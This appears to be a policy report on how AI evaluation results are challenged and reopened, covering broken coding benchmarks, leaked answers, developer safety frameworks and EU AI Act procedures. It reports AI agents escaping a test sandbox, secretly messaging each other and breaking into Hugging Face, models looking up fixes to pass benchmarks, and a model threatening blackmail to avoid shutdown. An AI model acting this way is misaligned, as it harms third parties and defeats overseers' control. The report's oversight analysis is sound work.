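OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken. Engineers who separately reviewed the same tasks counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

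This time, some tests rejected good solutions, and others checked so little that they passed incomplete ones. The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so at least 10 points of that record came from broken tasks. Those points could have come from lenient tests, lucky guesses or leaked answers. Because the errors ran in both directions, adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct the score.

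OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmarks but gave no corrected scores for earlier models in either announcement. Any past conclusion that relied on the old scores is now somewhat weaker, and nobody knows whether the true scores were higher or lower. A developer in this position should at least say which of its safety conclusions used the benchmark.

Replicating a score on SWE-bench Pro did not reveal the problems with its tasks. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, reproduced the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 before adding the benchmark to its public dashboard. This was a sensible check of CAIS's own software, but both organisations were using the same tasks. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.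 The contributor reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

### Leaked answers

A model can learn the answers to a test during training or find them while taking the test. Success on a task that nobody should be able to solve is a strong sign that this has happened. After GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, the company found that the model had learned some answers during training. One task required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

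OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task, and used another model to grade how much their answers revealed. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. SWE-bench Verified thus had leaks, which raise scores, as well as overly strict tests, which lower them.

The second problem turned up in SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, gives figures from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts, the model had looked up the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed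 off the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. These figures are second-hand, and Cursor has a competing model, though that model's score dropped by a similar amount.

Re-scoring is not enough here, because reviewers can find cheating in stored logs but can't tell from them what the model would have done otherwise. If Cursor had just struck out the 63% of successes that involved a lookup, the score would have fallen to about 32%. The model got 73% in the sealed test, so it could solve many of those tasks without looking up the answer.

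How much a leak matters in a dangerous-capability evaluation depends on what a real attacker would have. Criminals can search the web too, so Norvik has no reason to discount a result because N4 found a general hacking guide there. A walkthrough of Norvik's simulated network would be a reason to discount it, because someone attacking a real hospital's network wouldn't have one.

### Interests, missing details and disputed readings

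Some complaints are about the people behind a score or what they left out. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and can see the problems and solutions except for a held-out set of 50. This gives outsiders a reason to ask how OpenAI's models do on the held-out problems, though it does not show that any score is wrong. A much lower score on those problems would suggest that access had helped, but with only 50 of them, a small gap would be weak evidence.

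The same benchmark has produced conflicting results that were reported without enough detail to explain the difference. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Epoch's own test of OpenAI's o3-mini gave 11%. OpenAI had announced two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. The contributor did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher score and suggested several possibilities, including more computing power, extra tools and a majority vote over many answers. A rerun could not have settled the matter, because nobody outside OpenAI knew which setup to use. In such a case, the first step is to ask for a fuller report.

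Stronger elicitation calls for a re-evaluation, and sometimes for a corrected report. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) says that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound. If the better technique already existed at the time of the original tests, the testers should correct their report to say that they did not use it. If it was invented later, the report was accurate for its time but is now out of date.

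A score can also be correct when a claim based on it is too strong. Samadi examines the persuasion tests in OpenAI's report on GPT-4o. The model's voice mode was rated low risk and its text mode only marginally crossed into medium, but the heading readers saw first was "Medium". Adding the missing qualification would address a complaint about that heading.

The dispute over "scheming" evaluations, which test whether a model will misbehave or deceive people, was about how studies were designed and interpreted. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which AISI criticised many such studies for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and exaggerating their conclusions. In one experiment, an Anthropic model threatened to blackmail a fictional user who planned to shut it down. The researchers, who had deliberately closed off the model's other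 options, replied that they wanted to find out what a model might do under pressure and had said so. Other researchers pointed out that AISI's criticisms applied only to some studies, as AISI had acknowledged. Both sides agreed on what the model had written, so running the experiment again would not have helped settle the dispute.

### What the Hugging Face incident showed about test conditions

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The incident undermined several assumptions behind the test.

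The main evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which the model must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that before the incident none of the company's models had solved 198 of the tasks, and that some tasks may have no known solution. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they found ways to reach it and to leave messages for one another. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed.

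This makes any ExploitGym score from those runs hard to interpret. Agents that share discoveries are not making independent attempts, so the usual formulas for uncertainty do not apply. Many agents had also obtained the correct answer by cheating, which OpenAI's grader could not detect because it checked only the answer.

The incident was, however, stronger evidence of ability than the score, because the agents broke into a real company's systems. A test on a simulated network could not have shown that ability as clearly. But the agents worked as a large group and used a great deal of computing power, so it does not follow that one agent could do the same in a single run.

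OpenAI says it reassessed the models' behaviour and safeguards. It reviewed stored records from training and testing, and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It also built a new evaluation of how readily a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The tendency fell more than 100-fold with the harness and instructions used in ChatGPT, which is evidence about safeguards rather than capability.

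OpenAI also ran its current monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning, over the old records and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved its monitors during the investigation using hindsight about this incident, so the finding is a poor guide to how they would perform in an unfamiliar one. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

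Outside investigators from METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, while earlier public accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The incident also led another developer to reopen its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the open internet and broken into the systems of three organisations. The instructions had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Six runs would hardly change an average score, but they showed that Anthropic's description of the test conditions was false.

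Anthropic later widened the search. It singled out 9.2 million transcripts for closer study and found a fourth case, from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four cases occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. So when one customer finds a fault in a supplier's test, the supplier's other customers have good reason to check theirs.

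### Three tests of a challenge

Developers cannot reopen a result every time someone objects. This report proposes that they should reopen one if the challenge is new, credible and able to change the decision. These criteria are not a rule in force.

Evidence should count as new if the people who made the decision did not consider it, even if a colleague already knew. At OpenAI, for example, one team had seen an agent using the improvised message board in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Yet when OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand its importance. A critic who described it to them that day would have given them information they needed,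 even though others at the company already had it. An argument that the decision-makers have already weighed and answered does not become new when somebody makes it more forcefully.

**Is it credible?** A credible challenge includes checkable details, such as the checkpoint, the date, the settings and the number of failed and successful attempts. The critic's record and interests matter less once there are details to check. An anonymous message that points to a specific line in Norvik's logs is more credible than a famous researcher's general unease. The standard can also be higher when the consequences are greater. Epoch thought its AI-assisted review was credible enough to justify a public warning, but it waited for human reviewers before changing the scores.

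**Could it change the decision?** The quickest way to find out is to assume everything in the challenge is true. The FrontierMath corrections left the rankings similar, so they would make no difference to someone who only wanted to know which model was best, but they could matter a great deal to someone whose rule depended on a model scoring above 50%. This test needs no investigation, so it makes sense to apply it first. However, Norvik could dismiss ten small errors one at a time when together they would put N4 over the threshold, so it should keep a running list and judge the errors jointly.

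### How far should evidence move an estimate?

Credible evidence can still be weak. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much difference it should make. Let W mean that a clearance is wrong, R that it is right, and E the new evidence:

$$\frac{P(W\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid W)}{P(E\mid R)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the evidence would be if the clearance were wrong with how probable it would be if the clearance were right.

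Suppose a clearance has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the odds are 1 to 99. Evidence that is 1.5 times more likely if the clearance is wrong than if it is right raises the odds to 1.5 to 99, a probability of about 1.5%. Evidence that is 10 times more likely raises them to 10 to 99, or about 9%.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 clearances are wrong. If a certain kind of complaint follows 15% of the wrong clearances and 10% of the right ones, 15 complaints will be about wrong clearances and 990 about right ones, so only about 1.5% of the complaints are justified. If a better kind of evidence turns up for 20% of the wrong clearances and 2% of the right ones, the numbers are 20 and 198, and the clearance is wrong in about 9% of those cases.

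The hard part is estimating the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the evidence would be if the model were dangerous than if it were not. A screenshot of a model giving alarming advice has a ratio close to 1 if people post such screenshots after almost every release, whether or not the model is dangerous. A complete log of a network takeover has a much higher ratio, because a model that cannot take over networks will rarely produce one.

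Evaluators can calculate the likelihood ratio when the evidence is a count of successes. Suppose Norvik thinks there is a 1% chance that N4 succeeds in 30% of runs and a 99% chance that it succeeds in 5%. A university then tests the same checkpoint in the same way and gets three takeovers in ten runs. That result is about 27% likely if the success rate is 30%, and about 1% likely if it is 5%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 25, which raises the chance that N4 has the higher rate from 1% to about 20%.

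The starting estimate of the chance that a clearance was wrong matters as much as the strength of the new evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a 1% chance to about 9%, but it raises a 5% chance to about 34%. Starting estimates can also be badly wrong. Epoch's early estimate that 1 problem in 20 was faulty was about eight times too low. That estimate was about individual problems, not a test's overall conclusion, but it is a reason not to assume that a test is sound because a sample once looked sound.

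A conflict of interest also affects the starting estimate of how likely a result is to be wrong. If a tester would have reported a good result whatever the test showed, we learn almost nothing from the report, and the chance of error moves back towards what it was before the test.

Reviewers can combine separate pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if the pieces are independent. If two critics used the same faulty grader, their findings count as one piece of evidence. Whether a 9% chance of error is enough to reopen a clearance depends on how much harm a mistake could do and on the resources needed to act.

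### Must a challenger supply a reproducible demonstration?

A developer has good reasons to ask for a detailed, repeatable demonstration before reopening a result. Models produce plenty of dangerous-sounding text that would not work in practice, and a developer can't investigate a claim that gives no details. A single success may also be luck. AISI's complaint about anecdotal evidence applies to critics of an evaluation as much as to the people who ran it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is persuasive partly because it includes the prompts and the models' answers, so readers can compare them with the original fixes.

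That works for programming exercises, but a demonstration that a model gives real help with a biological weapon would itself be dangerous to write down and share. The requirement would also exclude people who are right but cannot use the original checkpoint or a version of it without safeguards. In the Anthropic cases, the company first reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so even these victims could not have demonstrated what had happened to them.

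A trusted outsider can examine the evidence in private instead. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers still cannot check the evidence, but they know who did and what the restrictions were. But six days is short for an incident that involved more than 70,000 messages and files, and the investigators concentrated on a single week.

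Anthropic discussed a similar review, in which METR would see all the transcripts and could draw new samples from the relevant models. It promised to publish one lightly edited transcript and withheld the others for the time being to protect the affected organisations.

In the author's view, a challenger should need less evidence to start an inquiry than to overturn a result. A specific allegation that the developer can check in its own records should be enough to start an inquiry. Anthropic began its review after news of a failure at another company, with no sign that its own tests had gone wrong. Before the developer overturns a result, someone other than the challenger should reproduce the finding or inspect the full evidence. If the details are hazardous, the challenger can give them to a government institute or another trusted tester, who reports only whether the demonstration worked.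 Sometimes the challenger can use a harmless task that needs the same skill instead.

A low bar for reopening a result need not overwhelm developers with allegations, because checking a named checkpoint, date and task takes far less work than searching every transcript. Few organisations could search 481 million transcripts, and none could do it every week. A developer can reasonably turn away a challenger who names no checkpoint, date or task and cannot explain why.

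## When do developers' own safety frameworks call for a new evaluation?

The large developers have each written a safety framework, a document that sets out the company's capability thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches one. These frameworks are mostly voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. They do call for new assessments, but nearly always in response to something the developer itself has decided or noticed. Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's gives outsiders the right to demand a new test, even if they have good evidence.

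### What sets off a new assessment

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for evaluations every three months. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) explains that one round finished three days late because staff wanted more time for elicitation, and that some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic thought these gaps were unlikely to have hidden much ability. In October 2024, it replaced the three-month schedule with a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute, adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training.

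Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, no longer contains either trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskier internal ones. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of a single model when it releases one significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

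These duties require Anthropic to analyse and publish, but they let it choose the tests. Anthropic considers it too early to specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Both of the duties between reports also depend on Anthropic's judgement, so a critic who thinks a new internal model is far riskier than the last one cannot start the 30-day period.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It ties testing to deployment rather than to a fixed schedule. A new or updated deployment needs assessment if it could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. A major change in how OpenAI offers an old model, such as publishing its weights, can also require assessment. OpenAI also commits to tracking improvements in elicitation and reassessing its evaluations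 as needed, though it decides when reassessment is needed.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, testers set an "alert threshold" below the dangerous level, so that a model should trigger an alert before it reaches that level, even if some time passes between rounds of testing. An alert leads to a closer assessment, so it is a useful trigger when the result is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

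Anthropic's policy has no separate trigger for incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, both Anthropic and OpenAI did more than their frameworks spelled out. Besides the reviews of old records described above, OpenAI tested Astra for the same behaviour before releasing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and that Astra never did.

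| | Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | OpenAI, framework of April 2025 and later practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time elapsed | A Risk Report every three to six months | No fixed interval |
| Capability gain | An analysis when a released model is significantly more capable, or within 30 days for a riskier internal one | Testing when a new or updated deployment might reach a threshold |
| Better elicitation | No separate trigger | Reassessment as needed |
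| Incident | No separate trigger | New tests after the Hugging Face incident |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership |
| Revising a conclusion | Later reports revisit some past decisions | A commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges |
| Outside review | Compulsory for a narrow class of reports; a company trust can request others | By agreement with OpenAI |
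| Publication | A public Risk Report that discloses each redaction | A system card at release, with dated updates |

### Who decides, and whether they can change their minds

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, are normally told of the decision afterward. Their approval is needed only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create.

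None of this is an appeal, because nobody outside the original chain of decision has the job of reviewing a contested result. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to investigate. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review, which explicitly covers whether the company followed its own procedures and excludes substantive outcomes. If Norvik had the same arrangements, an investigation and an annual review could both conclude that everyone had followed the rules and leave a false clearance of N4 in place.

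The closest thing to a rule on reopening is a look-back clause. If Anthropic starts using a risky model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must discuss whether that decision still seems reasonable in light of new information. The clause doesn't specify what should happen to the model if it doesn't, and it doesn't cover decisions to release a model to the public.

Anthropic can also change what a past result means by rewording a threshold. It has revised its definition of automated AI research twice since February 2026. One way to cross that threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because AI systems are doing the research. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This settled any disagreement about the earlier wording on that point without new testing. Anthropic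 records these changes and its reasons in a public log, so critics can check which wording applied to an old conclusion.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also leaves the final decision to the company's leadership, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, determinations "may be reviewed" with this group and overseen by the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. How much of the original evaluation staff remains is disputed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

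### The rewrite that OpenAI promised

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" its framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. The Hugging Face incident had shown the need for this, because the danger arose during an internal test, long before any release decision. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the model that escaped was not being monitored because the company had underestimated what it could do.

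No rewritten framework seems to have appeared by December 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The November post describes working practices, including a safety review before a model can move from research to use by employees and another before it reaches the public. In May, OpenAI published a separate governance document explaining how its practices fit legal requirements such as the EU's Code of Practice. In that document, OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

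Version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework, dated 15 April 2025, is still in force, but OpenAI describes much of what it now does only in blog posts. The new practices are stricter, which is good for safety, but they are harder to use in a dispute because a challenger can't point to a numbered commitment and show that OpenAI broke it.

### How Astra went from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's framework has two main levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

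On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that view the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It also said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model.

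The next 25 days included new tests as well as more analysis of the old ones. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. They are the most convincing part of the result because Astra could not have remembered them from a published report.

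Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built a complete attack on the browser. Opening a web page file was enough for the attack to escape the browser's protective "sandbox" and run commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

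The published evidence supports a high rating more firmly than it shows that the model meets the threshold as worded. The threshold requires success against "many" systems without human intervention. OpenAI describes expert-led tests on one browser and one operating system, but doesn't give the number of attempts or explain how much the experts helped. It also doesn't report any results from the government agencies and safety organisations mentioned in August. Someone who suspected a false alarm would have little evidence to examine. But the model did succeed in these tests, which is hard to dismiss, and the benchmark results came from the level of access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders, so tests with every restriction removed might have shown more capability.

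OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as a status of its own, with consequences from the first day, so it did not have to choose between an early declaration and doing nothing until the tests were finished. This did not reopen a settled decision, because Astra had no earlier final rating. Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. It determined that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. Rather than rely on that judgement alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

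OpenAI rated Astra Critical but judged its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, and released the model two days later alongside its *Safety overview* (2026). It planned to give only a small group of testers the most advanced cyber functions at first. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). When OpenAI tested whether the model could be talked into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, such as automated filters, would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

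### Outside reviewers before a conclusion is final

Outsiders have the most influence while the developer can still change its tests. This matters especially for a model with published weights, because the developer cannot take back copies that people have downloaded. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make it through further training. It planned to train a copy for harmful tasks, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning, and asked METR and other outside experts to criticise the plan.

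METR (2025) paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. A flaw in that one test might therefore decide whether a later model counted as High. OpenAI ran its experiments in light of the reviewers' advice and told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and it lists those it adopted and those it did not in an appendix to its model card, the document published with the model.

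The public list of recommendations is more useful than the total of nine out of 17, because one change to ProtocolQA could matter more than several improvements elsewhere. Readers can use the list to judge the refusals for themselves, and a later challenger could use it to show that a declined recommendation had turned out to matter.

METR reviews Anthropic by examining an argument that Anthropic has already written. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had access to redacted and unredacted drafts, and it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

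Anthropic published its sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, before METR had finished reviewing it, so the report's conclusion could still change. METR reviewed a version dated 11 February and a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR (2026) published both reviews, expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the revised version, and promised another review if the final changes affected its opinion. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in some places.

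The sharpest disagreement was over Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim. This updated review accounts for Anthropic's expected revisions, so the revisions had not resolved the problem. METR (2026) still recommends reading its original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Keeping both reviews online preserves a record of a developer's weak argument even after the developer corrects it.

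METR judged the quality of Anthropic's argument, and the risk could be very low even if Anthropic had failed to show that it was. Anthropic did not have to accept METR's view, because its policy lets reviewers publish criticism but does not let them suspend a conclusion.

Such a review isn't guaranteed either. Anthropic must arrange one only when a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. In the blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report and would have liked it to. When a review takes place, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive has normally approved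 the report. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

Reviewers under this policy receive a nearly complete report and can ask questions, but they are not guaranteed access to the model. They can therefore test Anthropic's reasoning but may not be able to replicate its results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took a more independent approach. METR made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, though it still depended on the cooperation of all four companies.

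OpenAI has begun to let some assessors work inside the company. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the assessment. Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by trial and error.

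These agreements concern behaviour and safeguards, so they offer no direct way to contest a capability rating like Astra's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. None of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a finding, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed object that this still makes it easy for the company to hide things.

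### Should a developer judge its own result?

Developers defend their discretion partly by arguing that it lets them act quickly. OpenAI restricted Astra further within days of seeing the first results, and an outside panel would probably have needed longer just to get access. Rigid rules can also make tests worse, as Anthropic found with its three-month interval. Anthropic later also dropped a fixed computing budget for elicitation, because new research can quickly make such details obsolete.

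Security is another reason to limit access. A full account of how a model breaks into a browser would be useful to attackers, and a complete Risk Report may reveal how a company trains its models. Anthropic has narrowed access even among its own employees. Since July it has guaranteed the unredacted report to at least 200 people instead of all regular staff, though the others still receive a version with few redactions.

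The developers also know their models best, and few people elsewhere could do the work. Anthropic describes outside review as an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

Critics reply that the company making the judgement also profits from the release. The argument from speed is weakest here, because it supports letting a developer impose precautions as soon as it suspects danger, as OpenAI did in August, but a developer's hurry to release a model is a reason to check its conclusion that the model is safe. Confidentiality agreements can meet much of the security concern, and METR has already reviewed unredacted material under such terms. Outsiders also don't need to know a model as well as its developer does to notice that a conclusion doesn't follow. METR found a gap in Anthropic's argument that remained after the planned revisions.

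Anthropic concedes much of what the critics argue. In its policy, it acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and that the best long-term arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. Until then, Anthropic leaves the decision to its own executives.

As a smaller change, developers could now promise to respond publicly, by a fixed date, whenever an outside reviewer finds that a conclusion lacks support. The developer would list the recommendations it accepted and declined, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and state whether the conclusion still stands in the meantime. Neither company's framework requires this. The developer would still make the final decision and keep control over dangerous details, but it would have to respond to a finding like METR's.

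## What challenge and review procedures does EU law provide?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the AI Act to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, test it and fine its provider (the company that puts it on the market). Developers in the EU are therefore no longer the only judges of their own results. General-purpose models are those that can serve as the basis for many different products. Providers of models that present "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these providers.

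A provider that disagrees with the Commission can object in several ways, but it can't appeal to a second technical body. Outsiders who suspect that a model was wrongly cleared can alert the Commission, but they can't force it to act.

| Route | Who can start it | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reassessment of a "systemic risk" designation | The designated provider, after six months | Whether the extra duties apply |
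| Evaluation by the Commission | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board, where the member states sit | The evidence about the model, which can lead to measures against it |
| Fine proceedings | The Commission, on its own initiative or after a complaint | Whether the provider pays a fine |
| Review by the EU courts | Usually the company that received the decision | Whether the decision or the fine stands |

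### Who can prompt the Commission to act

Among outsiders, the scientific panel has the most influence. It has 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must state the facts and the reasons for it. At least a simple majority of members must agree to it, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the panel's rules. That means 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The Commission may act on an alert or a request from the panel but doesn't have to.

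Downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, can complain under Article 89. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints that a model's provider has neglected its duty to evaluate the model or to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A firm that sells a hospital IT assistant built on N4 could complain that Norvik tested the March checkpoint but released the April one.

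The firm can't complain anonymously, and its whole business may depend on Norvik. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, warns that a supplier could retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access. Uuk asked for an explicit rule that keeps complainants' identities confidential. The final regulation has no such rule, although the Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially.

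The hospital association that objected to N4's release has no comparable right if its members only use such products. The European Commission's general complaint form, the *AI Act complaints tool*, does not cover infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. People with a professional connection to a provider can use a separate, anonymous whistleblower channel. Anyone else can write to the Commission or try to interest a member of the panel, but neither step starts a formal procedure.

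### Disputing a "systemic risk" designation

Suppose Norvik sells N4 in the EU and trained it with too little computing power for it to be classed automatically as a systemic-risk model. After a university reports that N4 took over a simulated network, 31 members of the panel vote in June for an alert. The Commission designates N4 as a systemic-risk model on 1 July. The Commission's criteria for such a decision include capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools.

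From 1 January, Norvik can ask the Commission to reassess N4 under Article 52(5). Its request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The Commission has to take the request into account but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses N4 and keeps the designation, Norvik must wait another six months before asking again. By then Norvik may have replaced N4 with a newer model.

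If Norvik retrains N4 in September so that it can no longer plan network attacks, it clearly has a new reason. But suppose Norvik learns in October that, before the designation, the university had tested a different company's model by mistake. Norvik would argue that discovering the mistake is enough, while the Commission could reply that the reason already existed in July. No published decision seems to have settled the question. The sensible reading would favour Norvik, because nobody can raise an error before finding it, but the wording doesn't guarantee that reading.

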